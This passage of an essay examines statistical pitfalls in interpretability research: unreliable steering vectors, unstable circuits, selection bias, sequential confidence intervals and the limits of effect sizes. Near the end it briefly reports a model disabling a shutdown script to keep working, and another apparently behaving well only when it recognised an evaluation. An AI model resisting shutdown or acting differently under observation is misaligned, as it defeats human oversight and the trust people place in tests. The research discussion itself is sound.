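| Taboo, normal, expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
| Expected, taboo, normal | 3.00 | −0.33 |
| Normal, expected, taboo | 3.07 | −0.97 |
| Normal, taboo, expected | 3.56 | 0.56 |
| Taboo, expected, normal | 4.13 | 2.18 |
| Expected, normal, taboo | 3.19 | 0.02 |

Across the five new arrangements, steering moved the intended judgements by an average of 0.29, about 6% of the original effect. A researcher who tested only the original arrangement would have found a large, highly significant effect that passed a random-direction control, but would have been mostly wrong about what the direction did.

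The random control was weak partly because it matched only the length of the vector. Gao and colleagues identified a small set of directions, spanning at most 16 dimensions, that strongly affect the choice between letters. The part of the steering vector in these dimensions made up 15.4% of its squared length but produced 96.3% of the effect on that choice. The remaining 84.6% produced 1.0%. The models' activations have more than 3,500 dimensions, so a random vector would have less than half a percent of its squared length in the dimensions that strongly affect the choice. A direction built only to favour one letter over another is a more demanding control. At the same length, it had about twice the effect of the original direction on the choice between letters.

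Some steering vectors follow the meaning instead of the letters. In a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, the vectors for three of the models again followed the letters, but Qwen's followed the meaning. In a dataset of everyday moral judgements, the combined results followed the meaning under all five new arrangements.

Gao and colleagues also steered two Llama-2 models with published directions for hallucination, refusal and sycophancy, and compared the effects on multiple-choice scores and written answers. Three language-model judges scored 918 answers, and their scores closely matched human ratings on a sample of 180. Steering towards hallucination increased it on both tests. Steering towards refusal greatly raised the multiple-choice score but had no clear effect on what the models wrote (−0.13, interval −0.54 to 0.18). Steering towards sycophancy slightly lowered the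 multiple-choice score but made the written answers more sycophantic (+1.11, interval 0.57 to 1.75).

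## Variation between inputs, uncertainty and selection

Nearly every effect size so far has been an average over many inputs. Suppose an intervention adds 1 to the logit difference on 60% of prompts and subtracts 1 on the other 40%. The average effect is 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2, although no prompt changes by close to 0.2. Collecting more prompts makes the estimate of the average more precise but doesn't make the average more representative of individual prompts. With 10,000 prompts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.18 to 0.22.

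Interpretability researchers can run the same prompt with and without an intervention and measure the effect on that prompt, whereas medical researchers can't observe the same patient both with and without a drug. Interpretability researchers already have these individual effects when they calculate the average, so examining them takes almost no extra work.

An informal post, *An Interpretability Illusion from Population Statistics in Causal Analysis*, describes a sparse autoencoder feature that seemed important for the indirect object task. The average over all prompts supported this, but the feature was involved in only one of the task's two sentence patterns, the one that mentions the repeated name first. The post recommends reporting the variance with the mean, and warns against removing prompts until the variance looks small, since that can become choosing data to suit the hypothesis.

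### Steering that works backwards

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, showed how common such splits are in steering. They built difference-of-averages directions for 40 datasets and tested them on two chat models, Llama-2-7b and Qwen-1.5-14b. Each question had two answers, one of which showed the target trait. They measured the logit difference between the answers at seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, and fitted a straight line. The slope is the change in logit difference per unit of strength, so a negative slope means steering pushes the model away from the trait.

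In several datasets, almost half the questions had negative slopes. In some, the slopes formed two clusters, much like the +1 and −1 in the example above. Tan and colleagues point out that earlier studies reported averages without error bars, which may have made steering look more reliable than it was.

The layout of the questions explained part of the variation. Tan and colleagues randomised which letter stood for the trait, so the steering direction shouldn't have favoured either one. Even so, steering worked better on some datasets when the trait was answer A, and on others when it was answer B. Balancing the letters can keep a bias out of the average, but the effect can still vary between questions.

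Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found similar reversals when they steered the same Llama model on 36 datasets at a strength of 1. The logit difference moved the wrong way on about a third of questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. All seven kinds of training prompt they tried gave a positive average effect but also many reversals.

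Braun and colleagues could partly predict which datasets would be difficult to steer. A difference-of-averages direction is the average of the differences between paired examples with and without the trait. Where these differences pointed in similar directions, steering had larger effects and fewer reversals. Researchers can check how similar the differences are before steering. But the study covered only one model and multiple-choice questions, so the figure of one third may not hold elsewhere.

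In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. Raising the strength to 8 almost always shifted the logit difference, but often made the model's text incoherent or off-topic. Some prompts may therefore have no strength at which steering both works and leaves the text usable.

The share of reversed inputs counts a drop of 0.01 logits the same as a drop of 2, so it is best read together with the mean effect divided by the standard deviation of the effects, which is the paired effect size d_z from the first section. If the effects follow a bell curve, either number determines the other. A third of inputs reversed corresponds to a d_z of 0.43, slightly below what Cohen called medium, and 3% reversed corresponds to 1.9. The conversion fails for datasets with two clusters, so a plot is necessary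 for those.

### How much a connection's effect varies

Circuits have the same problem. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, by Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, treats a circuit as an estimate that could have been different with other data. Most automatic methods estimate the effect of every connection on every prompt, average over prompts, and keep the connections with the largest averages. Each step can add variation to the resulting circuit.

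For GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues calculated the exact effects by patching each connection on each prompt. The standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean, which gives a d_z of about 2. They call this high variability, and it is high for someone looking at a single prompt. If the effects follow a bell curve, about a third of prompts have effects less than half the mean or more than one and a half times it. By psychologists' standards, though, a d_z of 2 is a very consistent effect.

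Exact patching takes separate runs for every connection, so researchers usually estimate the effects from gradients. They multiply the gradient, which is the rate at which the output changes for a very small change in an activation, by the full change in that activation. This gives the exact effect only if the output changes linearly with the activation. With these estimates, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean, so d_z fell below 1. Some of the extra spread is approximation error rather than a difference in how the network treats different prompts.

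The table puts these figures on the same scale as the steering results. The last column assumes a bell curve.

| Measurement | Standard deviation / mean | Mean / standard deviation (d_z) | Inputs with a reversed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection, exact patching | about 0.5 | about 2 | about 2% |
| Connection, gradient estimate | above 1 | below 1 | more than 16% |
| Steering with a third of inputs reversed | 2.3 | 0.43 | 33% |

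Even a d_z of 1 is good enough for estimating an average, since the standard error with 1,000 prompts would be about 3% of the mean. The cut-off causes the difficulty, because a connection whose average is just above it on one set of prompts can be just below it on the next and drop out of the circuit.

Méloux and colleagues used bootstrap resampling to test how much a circuit depends on the prompts used to find it. They made 100 new datasets by drawing prompts at random from the original one, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit in each. They compared pairs of circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in either. The index averaged 0.561 across three models and three tasks. Two circuits of 100 connections each with that index would share about 72.

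They tentatively suggest a minimum index of 0.8 for calling a circuit stable, which would mean sharing about 89 connections out of 100, and they want the field to discuss this figure. They ask researchers to add a caveat about the structure of any circuit that falls short.

Some connections in a circuit may be reliable even when the average is 0.561. For example, a method could always select the same 44 connections and select each of 112 borderline ones half the time. Its circuits would have about 100 connections, and a typical pair would share 72 of the 128 found in either circuit, an index of 0.56. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that their measure weights all connections equally and could miss such a stable core.

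Some of the circuits also reproduced the model's behavior poorly. On the indirect object task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, seven versions of the search produced circuits of 3 to 12 connections. These circuits gave different answers from the full model on 69% to 82% of prompts. It isn't surprising that methods disagree about which connections matter when none has found enough of them to do the task.

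The results for another task in the same model, completing a date range with a later year, are harder to dismiss. Two versions of the search found circuits of 10 and 28 connections, with only three in common, yet their error rates were 20% and 19%. Either the model has two ways of doing the task or the two circuits are different samples from one mechanism.

### Different circuits, one mechanism

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, directly tested whether circuits that look different compute different things. In their copying task, the model reads five words, a target word, ten unrelated words and then the first five words again, and should continue with the target. The words came from one of four frequency bands, from rarer to very common, or from a mixture. They searched for a circuit three times per condition in each of five Pythia models, which gave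 75 circuits.

Circuits from the same word-frequency band were slightly more alike than circuits from different bands. The gap in the Jaccard index was between 0.013 and 0.032, and its confidence interval excluded zero in every model. This gap alone does not show that the models copy rare and common words by different mechanisms.

If the connections found only for rare words are specialized for those words, adding them should help mainly with rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues started from the connections common to all five conditions and added those specific to one. In the largest model, nearly all of the benefit extended to the other conditions. Accuracy rose by 75.6 percentage points on the condition the connections came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by 1 point.

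The remaining 2.3 points were statistically significant (p = 0.028). The paper reports their Cohen's d as both 0.71 and 0.26. The larger value matches the formula for separate groups, and the smaller is presumably the paired version. Cohen's labels would put the same gap close to large or close to small, depending on the value used, but 2.3 points out of 75.6 is easy to judge without them.

Repeated searches within one band found circuits that differed even more in structure. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of connections appeared in all three searches. But when the researchers tested a circuit from one search on the data from another, its accuracy was 99.0% to 101.7% of its accuracy on its own search's data.

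The connections that vary between conditions are still useful. In the largest model, the connections common to every condition achieved only 14% of the full circuit's accuracy. Connections found in at least three of the five conditions achieved at least 99% in every model except the smallest. The model seems to have many interchangeable routes, and a circuit needs enough of them to work, but it doesn't much matter which ones. The same redundancy that makes single ablations look harmless also appears at the scale of whole circuits.

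The tests could have missed a small specialisation. Depending on the model, an advantage had to be at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points for the tests to have an 80% chance of detecting it. They also didn't compare token positions, or features within a component. To check the tests, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In the six models where ablation had confirmed that the rules used different components, the tests detected both the structural and the functional difference.

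For circuits from the same band, the average index ran from 0.385 in the largest model to 0.795 in the smallest. None of these averages reaches the 0.8 threshold proposed by Méloux and colleagues, although they intended it for bootstrap samples and these circuits came from newly generated data. The threshold is reasonable for claims about which connections make up a circuit but too strict for claims about what the circuit does, which researchers can test by running each circuit on the data used to find the other.

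### The largest of a hundred effects

Variation causes a different kind of error when researchers measure many components and report the ones with the largest effects. Suppose 100 components have no effect, and a researcher measures each with a standard error of 0.1. The largest estimate will be about 0.25 on average, or about 0.32 with 1,000 components. Taken alone, an estimate of 0.25 looks convincing, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.45 and a p-value of about 0.01.

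Selection also inflates estimates of real effects. If all 100 components had a true effect of 0.2, the largest estimate would be about 0.45, because the component with the largest estimate is usually one whose measurement error happened to raise it.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, describe the same bias in studies that get attention only when their results are statistically significant. They define the exaggeration ratio as the average size of the significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect. They call these overestimates Type M (magnitude) errors, and they call significant estimates in the wrong direction Type S (sign) errors.

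The ratio depends on how large the true effect is compared with the standard error. If the true effect is 2.8 standard errors, a study has 80% power and the ratio is 1.12. If the true effect is 1 standard error, power is 17% and the ratio is about 2.5. An estimate has to be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, so in the second case every significant estimate is at least about twice the true size.

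Their main example is a study of 2,972 people, which reported that 56% of the most attractive parents' first children were girls, compared with 48% for other parents. The difference of 8 percentage points was significant (p = 0.015), but its standard error was 3.3 points, and known factors rarely change the sex ratio by more than 1 or 2 points. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from a study of that size would exaggerate it eightfold on average and have the wrong sign 19% of the time. If the true difference were 0.1 points, a significant result would exaggerate it 77-fold on average and have the wrong sign nearly half the time.

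This calculation requires a plausible value for the true effect from outside the study, which is often the hardest part. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, notes that Gelman has since said he would not use the method in practice and sees its value as mainly rhetorical. The method is still a good explanation of why surprising results from small studies tend to shrink.

This shrinkage is well documented. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports new tests of 274 positive claims from 164 papers, more of them in psychology than in any other field. The median correlation was 0.25 in the original studies and 0.10 in the replications. Effects were smaller in replication for 80% of the papers whose effects could be compared. The article also describes the 58% drop in the median correlation as an 82% drop in shared variance, which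 looks larger because shared variance is the square of the correlation.

Selection doesn't explain all of the decline. Some replications differed from the originals in ways that may have mattered, and small samples, poor measurement and flexible analysis can inflate results. But the replicators chose only positive findings, so they expected some decline even if every original study had been done well.

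Interpretability researchers can avoid much of the problem by using more prompts. If the standard error in the example were 0.005 instead of 0.1, the largest of 100 null effects would be only about 0.013. More prompts don't help when the researcher has also chosen among sentence templates, layers, steering strengths or outcome measures. If she runs ten thousand prompts from the one template that worked, she gets a precise estimate for that template but learns nothing about the templates she dropped.

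### Fresh data

The simplest remedy is to use one set of prompts to choose the component and another to measure its effect. The chance errors that made its effect look largest on the first set won't recur on the second, so in the example with no real effects, the new estimate will be zero on average. Bayat Makou and colleagues split their data this way, using 70% of the sequences to find circuits, 15% to choose the cut-off for including a connection, and the last 15% for testing.

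The test prompts must not influence any of the researcher's choices. If she sees a disappointing result, adjusts the circuit and tests it again on the same prompts, she has started selecting on the test set. Fresh prompts from the same template can't show whether the effect exists in other kinds of sentence, so the test set should include all the kinds the claim covers.

A researcher with no data to spare can widen the interval instead. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of components tested, here 5% by 100. The interval around 0.25 then runs from −0.10 to 0.60, which includes zero. This prevents a false claim, but the estimate is still 0.25, and a reader who remembers only that number will overestimate the effect.

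### Intervals for researchers who keep checking

Stopping an experiment when the results look good is also a form of selection. An ordinary 95% interval assumes that the researcher chose the number of prompts in advance. If she checks after every hundred and stops as soon as the interval excludes zero, she will find false effects more than 5% of the time. Asiaee developed Certified Interventional Fidelity, a statistical method for evaluating explanations, to allow for this kind of checking.

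The researcher specifies the population of inputs and interventions that the claim covers. She also chooses a score between 0 and 1, such as the recovered fraction clipped to that range. The goal is to estimate the average score over that population.

One of Asiaee's experiments shows how much the choice of interventions can affect measured faithfulness. It compared a small network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Each test swapped some of those units' activations for their values on another image, in both networks, and checked whether the two still gave the same answer. They agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 69% of the time when the chance was 50%. A claim that the simplified network is 99% faithful is therefore incomplete unless it includes the 10% swap probability.

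The next step is the interval. For a score between 0 and 1 and a number of tests n fixed in advance, a simple interval extends to either side of the average by

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n),

where δ is the permitted error rate. With δ = 0.05 and 2,000 tests, this is 0.030.

To allow for checking after every test, Asiaee divides the 5% error rate, δ, among all the possible checks. The nth check gets an error rate of 6δ/(π²n²), and these rates add up to no more than δ however many checks there are. The chance that every interval contains the true average is then at least 95%, so the researcher can stop whenever she likes. The intervals are wider as a result, and after 2,000 tests the interval extends 0.070 to either side.

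A second version recovers most of the lost precision by accounting for how much the scores vary. For each possible value of the true average, a hypothetical gambler bets against that value at odds that would be fair if it were correct. If it is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting stake by 20. The values against which the gambler reaches that multiple are ruled out, and the rest form the interval. When the scores vary little, the gambler wins quickly against wrong values.

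Asiaee applied both versions to groups of heads from the indirect object circuit in GPT-2 small. The score was the fraction recovered after restoring the heads' clean activations on corrupted prompts, clipped to the range 0 to 1. After 2,000 tests, the simple intervals extended about 0.070 to either side and the betting intervals about 0.005. The last two columns show how many tests the betting version needed to establish that the average score was at least 0.90 or 0.95.

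| Heads restored | Average recovered fraction | Tests to establish 0.90 | Tests to establish 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 9 | 0.970 | 104 | 413 |
| 11 | 0.971 | 104 | 369 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

With the simple version, establishing 0.90 for the 13-head group took 1,875 tests, and 2,000 tests were not enough to establish 0.95. The number of tests needed to establish a claim also rises steeply as the estimate approaches the threshold. Establishing 0.95 took more than four times as many tests for the 7-head group as for the 13-head group, although their averages differ by only 0.013.

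The scores are hard to interpret even when their intervals are narrow. Restoring three heads recovers almost as much as restoring thirteen, but restoring a head near the output also restores the effects of the earlier heads that influenced it. The score of 0.964 therefore doesn't show that the three heads make up 96% of the mechanism. Clipping also helps narrow the interval by removing extreme values, but it can bias the average. The interval is valid for the clipped score, which may not be the quantity a reader has in mind.

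The method also lets a researcher concentrate on interventions that seem likely to expose failures. It gives less weight to interventions she has tried more often than the named population calls for, so that the average still represents that population. Choosing interventions this way brought little benefit in a comparison on the digit network, with five runs per method. Sampling that adapted to earlier failures took a median of 118 tests to expose a poor simplification, while ordinary sampling took 88. Adaptive sampling took 3,800 tests to establish that a good simplification was good, and ordinary sampling took 1,217.

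Asiaee states that the method certifies an estimate for a given score and population, but can't show that the score captures the right idea of a mechanism. Researchers who scan many circuits and report the best still need to correct for selection. The interval also describes only the average of whatever is scored. In the example that opened this section, a researcher could safely check the interval continuously, but it would still narrow around the average effect of +0.2. If the researcher instead scored each prompt 1 when the effect has the predicted sign and 0 when it doesn't, the same method would give an interval around 60%. Readers would then learn that the intervention has the opposite of the predicted effect on about four prompts in ten.

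## When small effects matter and large effects mislead

A tiny effect is normally a poor reason to believe an explanation, but once an effect is big enough to matter, its size is a poor guide to how much the component explains. Some of the largest effects in a network explain almost nothing about any particular behaviour. Yet interpretability researchers often treat a bigger effect as the mark of a better explanation. They build circuits from the connections with the largest effects, and in their papers they usually emphasise the component that recovers most of the behaviour.

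### The case for size

The philosopher James Woodward argues in *Making Things Happen* (2003) that a good explanation lets us work out what would have happened if things had been different. Suppose we explain why a model picks the right answer by citing the attention head from the earlier example, whose removal lowers the probability of that answer from 88.1% to 87.9%. The explanation is true, but the model would have been right almost as often without that head. Naming the parts whose removal would lower the probability to 50% explains the model's answer much better.

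Large effects also leave less room for rival explanations. In the 1950s, some sceptics thought that a hidden trait both inclined people to smoke and gave them lung cancer. Cornfield and colleagues (1959), in *Smoking and Lung Cancer*, showed that because smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers. Nobody knew of such a trait. If the risk had been only 1.1 times as high, a trait slightly more common among smokers might have explained it.

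A researcher who ablates a head doesn't face quite the same problem, because she changes the head herself. But an effect of 0.02 logits in a small experiment could still come from chance, or from the disturbance that almost any ablation causes. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that common methods produce plausible explanations even for untrained networks with random weights. Their title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "responses" in its brain because they hadn't corrected for the number of places they had looked. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test every finding against an explicit alternative.

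This is a good argument for requiring a minimum effect, but the minimum depends on what the rival explanation predicts. In MambaVision-T, even the most damaging block ablation did no more harm than shuffled disturbances of the same size, so its effect was no larger than the rival explanation predicted.

### Real mechanisms with small effects

Removing the main Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small does little damage because backup heads take over. Philosophers discuss the same problem with an example in which one assassin shoots the victim while a second stands by, ready to fire if the first doesn't. The first assassin killed the victim, even though the victim would have died anyway. Woodward's solution is to hold the rest of the situation fixed, including the fact that the second assassin didn't fire. The victim's death then depends entirely on the first assassin.

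An interpretability researcher can similarly freeze the backup heads at their normal outputs while she ablates the main ones. If the main heads do what the explanation claims, ablating them should then have a large effect. Redundancy is therefore a reason not to rank components by the effect of removing them one at a time, but a real mechanism should still have a substantial effect in some experiment the researcher can describe. However, she has to know which heads to freeze, and freezing them can put the network in a state it never normally reaches.

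Any minimum should also apply to the explanation as a whole, since a mechanism may consist of many parts that each contribute very little.

Averaging can also make a component's effect on a rare behaviour look small. Suppose a component affects only one prompt in 10,000, where the probability that the model conceals what it has done rises from 0 to 90%. Its average effect is 0.009 percentage points. A component that made the model 0.1 percentage points more likely to write "large" instead of "big" on every prompt would have an average effect about eleven times as large.

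A small increase in average loss can also hide a serious failure. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) discusses Goodfire's finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9% in models that send each token through a few of their parts, and compares this with one of the original aims of reverse-engineering, catching harmful behaviour that nobody expected. If the original loss is 2.0, a 2.9% increase is 0.058. If pruning raised the loss by 5 at one token in 10,000, that would raise the average loss by only 0.0005, less than a hundredth of that increase. Bushnaq (2024) similarly notes in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that a dictionary could miss 90% of a model's features and raise the loss by only a small fraction of a unit.

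The best reply is to measure the effect on the prompts where the behaviour occurs. On those prompts, which are one in 10,000, the component has a large effect of 90 percentage points. Effect size then still works as a test, but only for behaviour that somebody already suspects. If researchers don't know which prompts produce the behaviour, they can't average over them, and a good score on ordinary text is little reassurance.

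### Small effects that decide between theories

*When Small Effects Are Impressive* (Prentice and Miller, 1992) describes two kinds of psychology experiment in which a small effect can be strong evidence. In the first, the researcher changes almost nothing. Henri Tajfel and colleagues told schoolboys they had been grouped by something trivial, such as how many dots they had guessed were on a screen, and the boys still gave more money to members of their own group. In the second, the outcome ought to be hard to influence. For example, a defendant's looks should not affect a verdict, so even a slight influence would be notable.

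Such results are impressive because a serious theory predicts no effect. Some psychologists had thought that people would discriminate against another group only if the groups had a real conflict of interest. Mechanistic explanations rarely have a rival theory that predicts no effect. Hardly anyone expects a component's effect to be exactly zero, so finding a tiny effect refutes a claim that few people would make.

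Small effects are more informative when theories predict specific amounts. The point in Mercury's orbit closest to the sun shifts by about 575 arcseconds a century. Newton's theory accounts for about 532 of them. General relativity predicts the other 43, which helped persuade physicists to accept it. Similarly, suppose one account of a circuit predicts that a patch will move the logit difference by 0.05 and a rival account predicts 0.01. A precise measurement of 0.05 favours the first, even though no user would notice either change.

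The 0.04 difference between the predictions matters here. A rule that ignored every effect smaller than 10% of the behaviour would discard this evidence, so the argument counts against a fixed minimum effect size as well as against ranking by effect size. However, it helps only researchers whose explanations are precise enough to predict the size of an effect, and few explanations are that precise.

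### Dividing the credit

A component can account for 40% of a behaviour only if the behaviour can be divided among its causes. In *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes*, the geneticist Richard Lewontin (1974) argued that effects often can't be divided this way. He was criticising attempts to say how much of a human trait comes from genes and how much from the environment. If two men build a wall by laying bricks, we can count the bricks to find out how much each man built, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, we can't say how much of the wall each man built.

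The simplest example is an output equal to the product of two inputs, y = a × b. Transformers contain many such products. For instance, an attention head multiplies the strength of its attention to a token by what the head would write if it attended only to that token.

Suppose a rises from 1 to 3 and b rises from 1 to 4, so the output rises from 1 to 12. Raising a alone brings the output to 3, a gain of 2 out of 11, or 18%. But returning a to 1 after both have risen lowers the output to 4, a loss of 8 out of 11, or 73%.

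| How the share is measured | Share of a | Share of b | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise one input alone | 18% | 27% | 45% |
| Return one input to its starting value | 73% | 82% | 155% |
| Average of the two | 45% | 55% | 100% |

The first two rows correspond to patching in the two directions. The last row is the Shapley value, a standard way of dividing credit. Its shares add up to 100% because of how the method averages, and they still depend on the starting point. If both inputs had started at 0, the split would have been 50–50.

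Shares of variance are no more stable. Suppose the output is the product of a and b, where a is 2 or 4 and b is independently 9 or 11, with each value equally likely. Then a accounts for 91% of the variance in the output, b for 8%, and their interaction for 1%. If b is 0 or 2 instead, a accounts for only 9% and b for 82%, although a itself has not changed. Similarly, a head's share of a behaviour could change tenfold between two sets of prompts because other components behave differently.

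Lewontin's argument doesn't apply to the effect of a specified change. Lowering a from 3 to 1 while b is 4 still reduces their product by exactly 8. The argument is also much weaker when the causes' effects are nearly additive, as those of the S-Inhibition and Name Mover heads were when researchers set both outputs directly. Researchers should not rank components by their share of a behaviour until they have checked for interactions. They can still require a minimum effect for a particular change if they report what the other components were doing.

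### Bottlenecks, dials and switches

A large effect can also fit several explanations. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of changing how often a model refuses requests by replacing its activations at one layer. A researcher who does this can conclude that intervening at that layer changes refusal under the conditions she tested, but not that she has found the mechanism of refusal or that the result will hold for new attempts to bypass the model's safeguards.

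The layer might be a bottleneck that every task passes through. *The Neuroscience Lens*, another page of the Mechanistic Validity project, compares bottlenecks to a factory's power line. Cutting the line stops production, but the line isn't part of the process for making any particular product. To find bottlenecks, the page recommends ablating several circuits and measuring the damage to several tasks. The following figures are invented.

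| Part ablated | Accuracy lost on names (points) | Accuracy lost on dates (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Name circuit | 60 | 5 |
| Date circuit | 4 | 50 |
| First-layer activations | 75 | 70 |

Ablating the first-layer activations damages name completion the most, but researchers learn little from this about how the model completes names, because the ablation damages the other task almost as much. Ablating the name circuit damages name completion 12 times as much as the other task. Ranking components by effect size would put the first-layer activations first, and requiring a minimum effect size would not exclude them, so researchers also need a test for specificity.

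That test has to allow for components that contribute to more than one task. Induction heads help GPT-2 small complete names and continue repeated sequences, and they belong in the explanation of both.

In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), the philosopher Carl Craver counts something as part of a mechanism only if changing the part changes the behaviour and changing the behaviour changes the part. To test the second condition, *The Neuroscience Lens* suggests training a model until it can no longer complete names, then checking whether its Name Movers have stopped copying them. But Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016) object in *Constitutive Relevance, Mutual Manipulability, and Fat-Handedness* that it is difficult to change a behaviour without interfering with its parts directly. Training alters the heads' weights, so a change in the Name Movers could be a side effect of the training method.

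Woodward (2010), in *Causation in Biology*, uses a radio to illustrate another kind of specificity. Switching the radio off silences it. Turning the dial might leave the volume the same, but it determines which station is playing. Griffiths and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, quantify this difference in bits. A two-setting switch can provide at most one bit of information about the output, while a dial with eight equally likely stations can provide three.

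Ablation tests a component by removing it, which doesn't show whether the model's output varies with the information the component carries. To test whether a head carries a name, a researcher can patch in its activations from prompts with many different names and see whether the model writes the matching name each time. If it does, that is better evidence that the head carries the name than a large drop in accuracy after removing it. However specific the effect is, it still has to meet a minimum size.

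### Dormant pathways

A strong intervention may simply break the model, as when ablating one direction eliminated blackmail only because the model could no longer write properly. Others leave the output coherent but work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how this can happen in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*

Suppose a layer's activation has two coordinates. The first is 1 when the correct name is Mary and −1 when it is John, but later layers ignore this coordinate. The second is always 0, although later layers would respond strongly if it changed. The layer therefore doesn't affect which name the model writes, and replacing the whole John activation, (−1, 0), with the Mary activation, (1, 0), doesn't change the output.

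Now the researcher patches only the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. The Mary activation has a projection of 1/√2 on this direction, and the John activation has −1/√2. Replacing John's projection with Mary's moves the John activation by √2 along the diagonal, which adds 1 to each coordinate and gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1 for the first time, and the output changes greatly.

Makelov and colleagues found a direction like this in an MLP layer of GPT-2 small. Patching it had a substantial effect on name completion, while patching the whole layer had hardly any. They also showed that this kind of patching is closely related to editing facts by changing weights, which may explain why edits can succeed in layers where causal tracing shows little effect.

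Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues (2024) counter that Makelov and colleagues' definition of an illusion would also include some reasonable explanations, and that the examples found in practice are artifacts of how Makelov's team trained and evaluated the directions. Part of an activation can legitimately have a larger effect than the whole, because other directions in the layer may normally cancel it. A researcher who finds this pattern should check for cancellation before treating the larger effect as evidence of how the network normally operates. Dormant pathways are another reason not to rank explanations by effect size, since they produce large effects from parts that normally do nothing.

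### Effects on outputs and effects on loss

A component can also have a large effect that makes the model worse. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, measured the size of an effect separately from whether it helps, using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They rewrote the model as about 331 million "virtual weights", each describing the direct effect of one unit, such as a token or a learned feature, on another. A weight's effectiveness is how much it changes the model's output probabilities. Its helpfulness is how much ablating it raises the loss, so a weight that makes predictions worse has negative helpfulness.

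The model can complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE, in which the token "E" follows "IN". But the largest direct weight from "IN" is to the output "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Turner and colleagues call this an interference weight and attribute it to the model passing many connections through a narrow residual stream.

The weight from "IN" to "utions" does little harm. The effectiveness of a direct weight w from a token to an output is proportional to the average of w² × p(1 − p) over the places where that token appears, where p is the output's probability. A weight of 3 towards an output with probability 0.00001 therefore scores 0.00009, while a weight of 0.5 towards an output with probability 0.3 scores about 0.05, nearly 600 times as much. In the real model, the "utions" weight is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN".

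Large weights can also cancel out. One feature in the model detects line breaks in code, but its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. A path through attention contributes almost exactly the opposite position signal, so the two together add a roughly constant amount. The feature picks out line breaks mainly because negative weights suppress it at other kinds of white space.

Effectiveness is a better guide than the raw weights. In a sample of 1,111 weights, the least effective had almost no influence on the loss, those in the middle were a mixture of helpful and harmful, and the most effective were all helpful. Within each type of weight, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. This is the best evidence here for ranking by effect size, at least at the very top. The result makes sense because training to reduce the loss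 puts the most pressure on the weights that affect it most.

However, this evidence comes from one tiny model, and "helpful" means helpful on the training data. Helpfulness is also the wrong measure for explaining a mistake, because an interference weight that changes the model's answer from right to wrong belongs in the explanation of that answer.

Turner and colleagues also show how to set a minimum effect size when there is enough data to make a negligible effect significant. They estimated helpfulness from a billion tokens. The trained model's loss is 4.94 lower than that of uniform guessing, or about 0.000000015 for each of its 331 million weights. They use this figure as a margin, as in equivalence testing, though they call it naive and try several others. Any such margin identifies weights whose effects are too small to be worth explaining, without implying that the weight with the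 largest effect is the best explanation.

### Usefulness as the standard

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) propose judging research by what it lets people do. Their team at Google DeepMind used to aim for complete reverse-engineering of neural networks. It now recommends trying the simplest methods first and validating each project on a proxy task, a test with a measurable result that tracks the researchers' real goal.

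The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, partly trying to improve the loss recovered. In hindsight, they hadn't known what a smaller error meant or how small it needed to be. They learned more from practical tests. Classifiers built from autoencoder features generally did not work better on new kinds of data, although the team had expected them to. Autoencoders were more useful for finding things that nobody had known to look for.

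In another project, researchers investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused by conflicting instructions. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Anyone proposing a circuit to explain the behaviour would have to show what the circuit added to this explanation.

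Their standard still depends partly on effect size, but it compares an explanation with the best simple method instead of with zero, much as *AxBench* compared steering with prompting. A method with a large effect fails if adding a sentence to the prompt works just as well. This is a sensible way to choose a tool but a weaker way to judge an explanation, because a circuit can correctly explain how a model follows a prompt even if prompting is the easier way to control the model.

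A method can also be useful without establishing why it works. Nanda and colleagues' main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had shown no misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's evaluations, apparently because it recognised them as evaluations. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. But if the direction also contained concepts related to misalignment, subtracting it could have caused the behaviour directly. Nanda and colleagues doubt this, but say that researchers need to check.

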